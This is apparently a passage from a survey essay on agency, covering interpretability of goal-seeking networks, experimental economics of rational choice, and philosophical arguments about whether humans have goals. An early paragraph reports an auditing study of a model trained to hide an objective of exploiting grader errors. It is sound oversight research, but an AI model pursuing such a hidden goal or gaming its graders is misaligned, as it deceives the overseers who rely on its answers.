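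In an earlier study from 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues did look inside a network that moved a mouse through mazes towards cheese. They found 11 channels, or groups of internal signals, that tracked the cheese's location. By altering these channels, they could partly redirect the mouse to other places. The network also had other goals, which depended on the context, and information about the cheese was spread across many parts of it.

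This is good evidence that the channels affect where the mouse goes, but it is less clear that they represent a goal. A mouse misled about where the cheese is and a mouse that now wants something else could both go to the same empty square. To distinguish a belief from a goal, an experimenter would need to change what the network seeks without changing how it represents the maze.

In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, without an explicit world model. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's planned moves from its internal activity. When they altered the activity that represented a plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. The network therefore used these plans to choose its actions, which the theorems about world models don't establish. Arghal and colleagues got more mixed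 results when they intervened on a language model.

Goals in language models may be harder to isolate, because a model can adopt one from its instructions and drop it in the next conversation. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether people could find a more persistent goal. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known errors in the systems that grade a model's answers, and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. They used several methods, including reading the model's internal activity, testing its behaviour and searching its training data, so their success doesn't show that reading internal activity alone would have been enough. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the objective in advance, and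 there may be no single objective to find.

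## How closely do humans fit the idealised agent?

Most of the results so far hold exactly only for the idealised agent. People are the clearest example of agents we have, and economists and psychologists have spent decades measuring how far human choices depart from this ideal.

### Could any utility function explain the choices?

Economists can test whether someone's purchases fit a utility function without knowing what the person wants. Suppose a shopper spends 10 on apples and pears on each of two days, and the prices change overnight:

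| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket with 2 left over, so they seem to prefer Monday's. On Tuesday they could have bought Monday's basket with 2 left over, so they seem to prefer Tuesday's. If the shopper always likes having more fruit, no utility function fits both purchases, since each basket would need a higher utility than the other.

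The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a chain of purchases shows that someone likes basket x at least as much as basket y, they must never buy y when x costs less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys this rule if and only if some increasing, continuous and concave utility function explains all of them.

Afriat also proposed a score for people who break the rule. We shrink every budget to the same fraction e of its size, and count a purchase as evidence of preference over another basket only if that other basket fits within the smaller budget. The score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the shopper it is 0.8, because the smaller budget of 8 then exactly covers the other basket, so the shopper could value the two baskets equally. The contradiction also makes the shopper a money pump.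 A trader who buys each basket on the day it costs 8 and sells it to the shopper on the day they pay 10 for it makes a total profit of 4.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues applied this test to 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that changed each round. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted.

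The average score was 0.881. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. About 23 percent of the real participants never broke the rule, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested. But the theory has no cutoff for how close to 1 a score must be for someone to count as maximising utility.

Consistency also varied between groups. Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored about 3 points lower than people on high incomes. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds, although more rounds give participants more chances to contradict themselves.

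Choi and colleagues also found that a household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth if the person who handled its finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. The estimate barely changed when they controlled for other influences on wealth, such as past income. They take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, though a correlation can't rule out some unmeasured trait that raises both scores and wealth.

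A perfect score can also come from a foolish policy. Someone who puts every point in the blue account maximises the number of blue points and scores 1, even when each red point costs less and is just as likely to count. Anyone who cares only about money should treat the two accounts alike, so to detect such policies the researchers added a mirror image of each choice with the accounts swapped. This lowered the average score to 0.733. As with the traveller who went round in a circle, we find more inconsistency once we assume something about what the person wants.

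GARP is also weaker than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It requires only a consistent ranking of the options, so someone could satisfy it and still violate independence.

Later studies have measured more kinds of departure from the ideal. *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) used the same interface as part of a survey of 17 biases and found that most consumers had several of them. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices between almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments had covered. In the model that best predicted these choices, people weigh payoffs and probabilities differently from one problem to the next.

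### Preferences that run in circles

Amos Tversky looked for people whose preferences form a cycle. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) he used five gambles, each shown as a payoff and a disc with a black sector for the chance of winning:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

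Neighbouring discs look almost the same, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference in probability and take the higher payoff. The difference between a and e is obvious, so he expected the same people to choose the better chance of winning.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weeks, each chose 20 times between every pair. One student took a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but took a over e only 15 percent of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle of this kind in their majority choices, and Tversky found it statistically significant in five. Another student described using exactly the rule Tversky had predicted. When asked whether this rule might lead to a cycle, the student thought not but wasn't sure.

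Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a cycle in majority choices doesn't show a cycle in preferences. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearest of three places:

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
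| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She prefers the alumni centre to the library on two days out of three, the library to the coffee shop on two, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre on two. Her preferences form a cycle when totalled across days, although there is none in her ranking on any single day.

If someone switches between transitive rankings in this way, their choice probabilities must still satisfy

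P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Tversky's first student took a over d 45 percent of the time, so for a, d and e the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. The student's choices broke the rule in five other places too. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce violations this small (p = 0.34). Of Tversky's eight students, Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one.

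They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two further sets. One student violated the rule significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did in the set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. *Risky decision making* reports that other attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern have also failed.

This defence of transitivity gives up another part of the ideal, a fixed ranking of the options. The professor never has circular preferences, but no single ranking of the three places explains all her choices. Because we know where she teaches, we can explain them with a fixed utility function that favours a short walk. Nobody has identified a similar factor to explain why a student takes gamble a at one moment and gamble b at the next.

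Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to separate preferences from noise by using the time people take to choose. When two options seem almost equally good, people take longer and make more mistakes, so mistakes should tend to be slow. The researchers conclude that someone really prefers x to y if, for every time limit t,

P(chooses x within time t) ≥ P(chooses y within time t),

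with a strict inequality for at least one t.

They applied this test to two earlier experiments. One participant usually chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425, and usually chose the 38 percent chance over a 35 percent chance of $450. But 60 percent of the time, the same participant chose the 35 percent chance over the 41 percent chance, forming a cycle. All three preferences passed the test. Another participant's cycle looked similar but failed because one of its three preferences did not hold at every time limit. In a rougher check, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that 11 percent of all possible cycles in one experiment, and 14 percent in the other, occurred and consisted entirely of quick decisions.

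They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles that pass the test. This conclusion applies to models in which response time depends only on the strength of preference. If people decide faster in some moods than in others for reasons unrelated to strength of preference, a mixture of transitive rankings might still produce such a cycle. Ranyard and Taylor treat intransitivity as something that varies between people. Their model of Tversky's task predicts transitive or intransitive choices depending on its parameters, and they fitted it to six replications.

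On this evidence, circular preferences probably exist, but they are hard to find outside choices between very similar gambles. Violations of other axioms are stronger evidence that humans don't fit the ideal.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In a typical experiment on preference reversal, people see one gamble that offers a high chance of a modest prize and another that offers a low chance of a large one. For example:

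- **Safer bet:** a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- **Riskier bet:** an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Two bets, one safer than the other, each pay about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, but ask for more money to sell the riskier one. If they prefer more money to less, they rank the safer bet higher when choosing but lower when setting prices.

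Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, explained this by how people price a gamble. They start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually not far enough, whereas a choice between two gambles has no natural starting point. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they set out to discredit it as applied to economics by paying people for their decisions and ruling out other explanations.

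The reversals persisted when participants had incentives. Participants who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 56 percent of the time without incentives and 70 percent of the time with them. The opposite reversal happened only 11 and 13 percent of the time, respectively, so careless mistakes that were equally common in both directions can't explain the difference. *Preference Reversals* (2010) notes that incentives had little effect on the overall rate of reversals in these early studies.

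A preference reversal need not mean that someone's preferences are circular. Experimenters often encourage participants to state their true price for a gamble by drawing a random offer and buying the gamble if the offer is above the stated price. Theorists later showed that this procedure gives people a reason to state their true price only if their preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Someone whose preferences are transitive but violate independence could therefore appear to reverse them.

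The reversals also depend on the setting. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had participants bid for gambles in an auction. After five rounds, the bids generally agreed with the participants' choices, and reversals in the two directions became equally common. Repeating the individual pricing task five times did not have this effect. Collins and James (2015) point out that the auction also changed the problem, because participants were no longer making an individual decision.

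The auction may have helped people discover what the gambles were worth to them, but they may also have learned what other people would pay. If so, agreement in the fifth round doesn't show that they already had consistent values in the first.

### The Allais pattern and prospect theory

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate the independence axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky tested a simple version in 1979. Eighty percent of people chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. In the same group, 65 percent chose a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

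If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the majority choices imply

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000).

Dividing the lower line by 0.25 gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the upper line. No utility function fits both choices, however much or little the person dislikes risk.

Noise might explain part of this pattern. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so random errors of the same size have more effect. If 80 percent of a group with identical tastes chose the safer option at first, a standard model of such errors predicts that 59 percent would choose it after the cut. That share could not fall below 50 percent, or below 40 percent if tastes differed. Kahneman and Tversky found 35 percent, which is too low for this kind of noise alone to explain, though the gap is small for a sample of 95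 people.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues describe more recent experiments in which participants put a monetary value on each gamble instead of choosing between two. The valuations showed little sign of the Allais pattern, but it returned when participants made paired choices. The experimenters suggested that people may satisfy expected utility theory but make random errors when choosing. If so, people violate independence less often than the usual evidence suggests.

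Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to explain the Allais pattern and several others. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss counts roughly twice as much as an equal gain. They also replace probabilities with decision weights. In typical estimates from 1992, an 80 percent chance gets a weight of 0.61, a 25 percent chance 0.29 and a 20 percent chance 0.26, and a gain of 4,000 is worth 1.29 times as much as a gain of 3,000. Taking the value of 3,000 as 1, the theory compares

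1 with 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.79, so the certain 3,000 wins, and

0.29 with 0.26 × 1.29 = 0.34, so the chance of 4,000 wins.

The reference point explains the results of another of their experiments. One group imagined receiving 1,000 on top of what they owned, then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000, and 84 percent took the certain 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 percent took the gamble. Yet both groups were choosing between ending up 1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer.

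These results have held up well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They replicated 94 percent of the individual results and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts, though the effects were often weaker than in the original.

A defender of the ideal could account for the reference point by defining utility over gains and losses instead of final wealth, but this would not explain the Allais pattern, in which every outcome is already a gain. It would also make a person's preferences depend on how an experimenter words the question, and most people would probably not want to answer the two problems differently once they noticed that they were the same.

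### People as planners in one another's eyes

Despite these results, people predict one another fairly well by taking what Dennett called the intentional stance. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether this skill resembles a calculation. They showed people short animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, then paused them and asked how likely each goal was.

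Their model assumes that the figure plans efficient routes but sometimes errs, choosing each step with probability proportional to exp(β × value of the step). It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the steps, which psychologists call inverse planning. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and the figure takes a step that has a value of 1 for reaching A and −1 for reaching B. The only other possible step has the opposite values. If β = 1, a figure heading for A takes the first step with probability e/(e + 1/e) = 0.88, and a figure heading for B takes it with probability 0.12. The observer should therefore be 88 percent sure that the goal is A after one such step and 98 percent sure after two.

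The best version of the model had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average ratings. In the first experiment, this version allowed the figure to change goals on the way, as Orseau and colleagues had to do for their triangle. Infants also seem to assume that figures pursue goals efficiently. In a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, one-year-olds watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer at a circle that still jumped than at one that went straight across, which suggests that they expected the direct route.

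These experiments measured how people interpret behaviour, not how they choose. The figures in the mazes were drawings with no plans of their own. The success of inverse planning in daily life is better evidence that people roughly fit the ideal, since assuming that others plan would be of little use if they rarely did. But this evidence concerns simple tasks such as walking to a shop. And although the model's noise term allows for occasional mistakes, those in the Allais pattern and preference reversals mostly go in one direction.

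### Good use of a limited mind

An ideal agent considers every option at no cost. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, asks instead which way of thinking gives the best results after subtracting the cost of thinking:

choose the procedure that maximises E[utility of the result] − cost of the time and computation used.

Edward Vul and colleagues showed in 2014 how this can justify choices that look careless. Suppose someone has to guess which of two things is true. They can't read off the probability p that their evidence supports, but they can imagine possible outcomes one at a time, each of which favours the right answer as often as p says it should. They go with the majority of the outcomes they imagine. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, they are right this often:

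| Outcomes imagined | Chance of being right | Correct answers per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guess) | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 0 |

The last column assumes that imagining an outcome takes 1 second and acting on the decision takes 10, in which case it is best to imagine a single outcome. Someone who does this will answer differently on different occasions, even with the same evidence and goals. If the evidence favours one answer with 70 percent probability, they will give that answer only 70 percent of the time, and an economist who saw only their choices would find those choices inconsistent.

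If the theorist can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour, any behaviour can be called resource-rational, so the label doesn't show that humans fit the ideal. The theorist could always say that the procedure the person used took no effort and that every alternative was exhausting. Shah's utility function can be made to fit any behaviour in the same way.

The theory makes risky predictions only if we set the penalties for time and error in advance or vary them deliberately. Lieder and colleagues varied them in a 2018 study of anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay too close to a starting value. If people stop adjusting because further thought isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when time is penalised more heavily and more when errors are. In two experiments that varied these penalties separately, participants did both. A theory that treats anchoring as a fixed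 defect would not predict this.

Preference reversals are less favourable to the theory. If people gave inconsistent prices only to save effort, paying them for good decisions should have reduced the reversals, but Grether and Plott found no reduction. One could reply that the payments were too small or that the participants did not know a better procedure. The first reply can be tested, because if it is right, large enough payments should reduce the reversals. The second could excuse any failure unless there is independent evidence of which procedures a person can use.

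Even where resource-rational analysis succeeds, it supports a different ideal from the one the tests began with. This ideal is the best procedure for a limited mind, and the resulting actions may violate every axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The analysis also does not explain how the procedure is selected. People can't compare every way of thinking before they start, since the comparison would itself take thought. Much of the selection must therefore come from evolution and learning, so part of the optimisation happens outside the individual decision, as it did for the thermostat and its designers.

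### Several systems in one person

Some psychologists and economists explain inconsistent behaviour by dividing the person into systems that can disagree. These systems resemble the committee of subagents, but they are supposed to be real parts of the mind that work differently. Such a model explains the behaviour, rather than just redescribing it, only if it predicts something that a single utility function doesn't.

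One common division is between a habit system, which repeats actions that have been rewarded before, and a planning system, which works out what each action will lead to. The two produce different behaviour when an outcome loses its value. In experiments by Christopher Adams in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food, and he then made them ill after they ate it. Afterwards, rats with little training pressed the lever less, but rats with a lot of training kept pressing, even though they no longer wanted the food. If the rats had been maximising a utility function over outcomes, both groups would have stopped.

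The evidence for this in humans is weaker. A 2009 study found that longer training made people less sensitive to an outcome losing its value. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not have this effect.

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a different test in 2011. A participant chooses between two options, left and right. Left leads to room A 70 percent of the time and to room B otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each room may contain a reward. Suppose someone chooses left, ends up in room B and finds a reward. A habit system would choose left again because that choice was rewarded, whereas a planner would choose right because it leads to B more often. People's choices looked like a mixture of the two. In a later study by Ross Otto and colleagues, the mixture shifted towards habit when participants also had to keep numbers in memory.

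The mixture of habit and planning may partly reflect confusion about the task. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants much clearer instructions, and nearly all of them then chose like planners. They also showed that someone who plans with a wrong model of the task can appear to mix habit and planning. A single system that saves effort when it is busy would also plan less during the memory task, so the effect of that task is not decisive either.

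Another division explains problems of self-control. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a far-sighted planner and a series of doers who each care only about the present. In a simpler model with similar consequences, a person gives full weight to rewards available now and, say, 80 percent to all later ones. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the person compares 100 with 88 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they compare 80 with 88 and prefer to wait, but on the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100.

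A planner who expects this should be willing to give up the option of taking the money early. Someone with one fixed utility function over outcomes has no reason to pay to remove an option, because they can just not choose it. In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered 710 customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount of their choosing. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 percent of them opened one. After a year, savings had grown substantially more among the customers who received the offer than in a control group. Some who opened an account may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives asking for money rather than from themselves, but women whose earlier answers showed the change of mind described above were especially likely to sign up.

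The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2001 that a single set of consistent preferences can also produce a demand for commitment. The preferences have to be over menus, or sets of options, instead of over the option finally chosen, and they have to reflect how unpleasant it is to resist the most tempting option on the menu. Someone with these preferences would rather have only salad on offer than salad and cake, even if they would order the salad either way. A planner who must spend effort restraining a doer would make the same choice, so we may not be able to tell from the menus people pick whether a person contains one system or two.

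## Is there a fact about whether humans are agents?

The experiments on choice measure how far people fall short of an ideal, which requires assuming that people have preferences and that their choices express them more or less well. In 2019 Charlie Steiner, a physicist by training who writes about value learning, questioned that assumption, arguing that humans are not agents, in the same sense that a thermostat is not one.

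### From a thermostat to a person

Steiner imagines a very simple thermostat, with one temperature sensor, one set point, and one output that turns on the furnace when the sensor reads too low. His argument has five steps:

1. In an ordinary house, we can predict what the thermostat does by supposing that it wants the house to be at the set point.
2. If somebody blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat doesn't try to unblock them. It now behaves as if it wanted only the lower floor to be at the set point.
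3. We can correct the description to cover both cases, then correct it again for other changes. Each correction makes the description more concrete and less about wanting. We end up with something like "it wants to raise the output signal when the input voltage is below the dial's voltage", and by then we may as well drop "wants" and use physics.
4. The same happens with people. In the environment of our ancestors, Steiner would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are available, he eats those, so "wants things that taste good" predicts him better. If somebody pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave like someone who wants more heroin, and to predict that we would need anatomy and chemistry.
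5. The fruit description didn't fail because Doritos satisfy his true values better. It failed because the environment had moved outside the range where that description works. The same is true of every other description, so there is no level of detail at which a person's true values can be found.

The comparison between the thermostat and the person is weaker than it looks. When we correct our description of the person, we mostly change what they want, rather than dropping the wanting altogether as we do with the thermostat. Someone addicted to heroin finds a new dealer when the old one moves away, borrows money and hides the habit from their family. We can predict all this from a desire for heroin and some beliefs about how to get it. Chemistry explains how the desire arose, but predicting the behavior from chemistry would be hopeless in practice. The heroin case therefore shows that changing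 the brain can replace a person's goal, which is compatible with the person having had one goal before and having another now.

The blocked vents also have two possible explanations. A person downstairs who doesn't know that the bedrooms are cold won't unblock the vents either. If we tell them, they will probably go upstairs and do it, but we can't tell the thermostat.

Even if we accept the first four steps, it doesn't follow that people have no goals. The measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and gives a larger number. No ruler gives the true length, but Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's by any sensible ruler. Claims about what people want can work the same way. Whether Steiner prefers fruit to Doritos depends on which description we use, but he prefers a ripe strawberry to a handful of gravel on any description that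 gives him tastes at all.

So the argument shows that a person's goals are not unique. Steiner described his position in much these terms in the comments on his post. He said that humans do want things in the usual sense, because models in which humans want things are useful for predicting them. But he denied that there is a single privileged way to get from a person's physical state to what they want. That claim is narrower than "humans aren't agents". He expressed it better in the title of a 2022 post, where he advised people to talk less about "the human's utility function".

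### Replies from the comments

One commenter objected that anyone who builds an AI already wants something from it. Someone who says it would be bad if the AI treated humans as agents must mean bad according to what somebody wants, and so relies on the idea they reject.

Steiner answered that by "bad" he could mean bad according to what he happens to want, as he models himself at the moment. The commenter might reply that this picks out a privileged model after all. Steiner denied this, because he uses several models of himself, all of them vague and fallible. He also rejected the idea that his eventual choice would reveal what he had wanted all along, because "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

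The commenter then agreed that inferring such a want from a person's physical state would take much more psychology or philosophy, perhaps including a definition of a fair bargain among the person's conflicting wants. The objection therefore works against the claim that nobody wants anything, but it doesn't show that a person's wants have one correct description.

The same commenter also argued that a good model of humans must explain where models of humans come from. People who only responded to stimuli would not spontaneously write a book about control theory, and a model of a person as a complicated thermostat would not predict that the person writes a post comparing people to thermostats.

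Steiner proposed two models that might predict the post without treating its author as an agent. One is a simulation of every particle. The commenter accepted that it would work with enough computing power, but pointed out that no human could use physics to predict that humans will invent physics. The other is a model of the mind's parts in which no single part represents a want. Several parts, which sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes conflict, together produce everything people say about wanting. Steiner said that if a model like this worked well, it would be a counterexample to the idea that the evidence favours models that include wants.

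The commenter replied with the example of Garry Kasparov. We can be sure that he will beat a random chess player, although we can't predict his moves. To get the same prediction from a model of the parts of his mind, we would need a model that plays chess as well as he does.

There are two ways to forecast a game, and comparing them makes the point clearer. An observer can forecast the result directly, or can forecast each move and combine the forecasts:

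P(Kasparov wins) = Σ P(move 1) × P(move 2 | move 1) × …,

where the sum runs over all the games that he wins. The two answers agree if the observer reasons perfectly. But suppose a club player forecasts Kasparov's moves using only their own understanding of chess. They are then simulating another club player, so the second method gives Kasparov about an even chance against a typical member of the club. The direct forecast gives him a chance of nearly 100 percent, and the direct forecast is right. When we can predict where a system will end up better than we can predict how it will get there, treating it as pursuing a goal is doing real work.

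The commenter conceded that statistics would also work. A bookmaker who knows nothing about chess can look up Kasparov's results. The intentional stance has an advantage when there are no past results, such as when Kasparov is about to play a new chess variant. Even then, several goals predict the same result, as with the mouse and its cheese.

A different commenter thought that the thermostat analogy leaves out introspection, since people can ask themselves what they want and thermostats can't. The commenter was quoting an older discussion about a robot that shoots at anything blue. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI, had imagined giving this robot an explicit goal through a program that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and assigns negative utility to blue ones. The real world contains no such grid, so it is unclear what the robot actually wants. A user called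 steven0461 answered that the robot doesn't care what it actually wants, but humans do, because they have extra structure that the robot lacks. Wei Dai summed this up by saying that our actual values come from our being philosophers rather than from our being consequentialists.

The robot clearly has a goal, and its programmers could point to the line of code that specifies it, but nothing links that goal to the world. Someone who wants to appease a ghost can be in the same position. Finding a stored goal in a person's brain would therefore not always settle what the person wants.

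Steiner mostly agreed about introspection, but he doubted that it would provide a unique answer. Introspection is good at producing sentences but much worse at producing a utility function over states of the universe. There is also no separate part of us that introspects. Dividing the mind into parts requires another model, which involves free choices of its own.

Both points seem right. Introspection separates people from thermostats, and it affects what they do, since someone who concludes that they don't want to be a lawyer may resign. But introspection can be mistaken or incomplete. The student who told Tversky exactly how he chose between gambles was unsure whether his rule could lead him to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

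### Four choices an observer makes

Steiner changes the environment and the level of detail. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues consider the other choices an observer makes. They argue that whether a system meets each of their four conditions for agency depends on a reference frame, which consists of a boundary, a set of variables for working out what caused an action, a principle for deciding what counts as pursuing a goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting.

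**Individuality.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of how they sense and act, or just an object in their hand. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations, an observer can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and the program's random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that basic quantities, including which policy is best, can change with the boundary.

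**Source of action.** A bird starts the movement when it flaps its wings, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball moves because of the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues use the causal test in *Discovering Agents* to make this distinction precise, and conclude that in some cases the test identifies an agent with one plausible set of variables but not with another.

**Goals.** As in the broken thermostat example, an observer can attribute a goal to anything with outputs. The observer could even say that a rock is trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires an extra principle, such as Occam's razor or usefulness for prediction.

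**Adaptivity.** In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh remarked that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese seems to adapt, because it does different things on different runs, but it also follows the same rule every time, which suggests that it doesn't. Abel and colleagues proved in 2023 that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we count.

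These arguments are not equally strong. Moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about. "Is the person an agent?" and "Is the person with the stick an agent?" are separate questions, and the answer to both can be yes. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

The argument about sources of action shows only that the variables matter in some cases. Its conclusion would apply to people only if there were a plausible set of variables on which an ordinary adult is not the source of anything they do. The argument about goals shows that we need a principle. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of principle arbitrary, but that claim needs further argument, since some principles may be much better than others.

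They describe their definitions and arguments as purely philosophical, and they give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof that agency depends on one. They speculate that the components needed for both already exist. For example, a boundary could be a cut in a graph or a Markov blanket.

A finished theory of agency would need a rule for converting verdicts from one frame to another and a list of verdicts that all reasonable frames share. Nobody has yet found either. Physics has both for velocity. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one into the other. Every observer also agrees that she is moving 1 metre per second faster than the seated passengers.

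### Patterns that anyone can check

Dennett answers the charge of arbitrariness in *Real Patterns* (1991). He says a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

Suppose a picture of black and white stripes has 900 dots, and someone flips some of them at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Alternatively, we can describe the stripes, which takes, say, 30 bits, and then list the flipped dots. If a tenth of the dots are flipped, listing them takes about 422 bits, for a total of 452. If a quarter are flipped, the total is about 760. If half are flipped, the total is 930, which is more than listing every dot takes, so the pattern is gone. Whether the pattern is there doesn't depend on what observers think.

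Describing a system in larger units can also make it easier to predict. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. One shape made of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict that the glider will be 100 squares away after 400 steps, if nothing gets in its way, without working out what each cell does in between. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but whether the prediction is right doesn't depend on the observer's interests. People could also build a chess computer out of such shapes, and the easiest way to predict its moves would be to think about chess.

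Two observers can still disagree about which pattern is there. One describes the 900 dots as plain stripes with a tenth of the dots wrong, which takes 452 bits. The other describes them as a more complicated pattern with only a twentieth of the dots wrong. That pattern takes 194 bits and its exceptions take 258, so the total is also 452. If somebody extended the picture, the two observers would predict some of the new dots differently. Dennett thought two accounts of a person's beliefs could differ like this, even in their predictions, with no deeper fact making one of them correct.

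This is close to what Steiner says about the fruit, the Doritos and the chemistry. The first description is short and has many exceptions, and the last is enormously long and has few. Dennett still thought people have beliefs. He called his view mild realism and placed it in the middle of a range. Jerry Fodor and Donald Davidson were stronger realists. Davidson held that rival interpretations of a person differ about as much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. On the other side, Dennett took Richard Rorty to hold that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist.

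Compression therefore gives us a way to rank descriptions. "The rock wants to be at the bottom" compresses the rock's behavior no better than "the rock is heavy". Abel and colleagues similarly mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames. Steiner's remarks also allow for a ranking. In another comment, he said we should be very confident that simple descriptions in terms of chemistry will not capture what people ordinarily mean by "our values".

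The ranking still depends on which variables we count as data, but once we have chosen them, it is a matter of calculation. Dennett's picture is already divided into dots, whereas with a person, an observer has to choose whether to predict the position of every molecule or acts such as opening the fridge. Knowing that someone is hungry makes a description of their acts much shorter, but proportionally it barely shortens a description of their molecules.

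*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 essay, argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system "is" an agent. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied in the comments that the same is true of any claim that X is Y. If he is right, the claim that humans are agents is as secure as the claim that Everest is a mountain. A critic could object that we can't conclude that there is no fact about the sky's colour just because we can't be certain it is blue, but rejecting Worley's general claim on those grounds wouldn't give agency a special problem either.

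### Is agency a natural kind?

Gold is a natural kind. If we find out that a lump of metal is gold, we can infer its density and melting point, because both depend on the structure of its atoms. But gardeners call a plant a weed because they don't want it, and we can infer little about its biology from the label.

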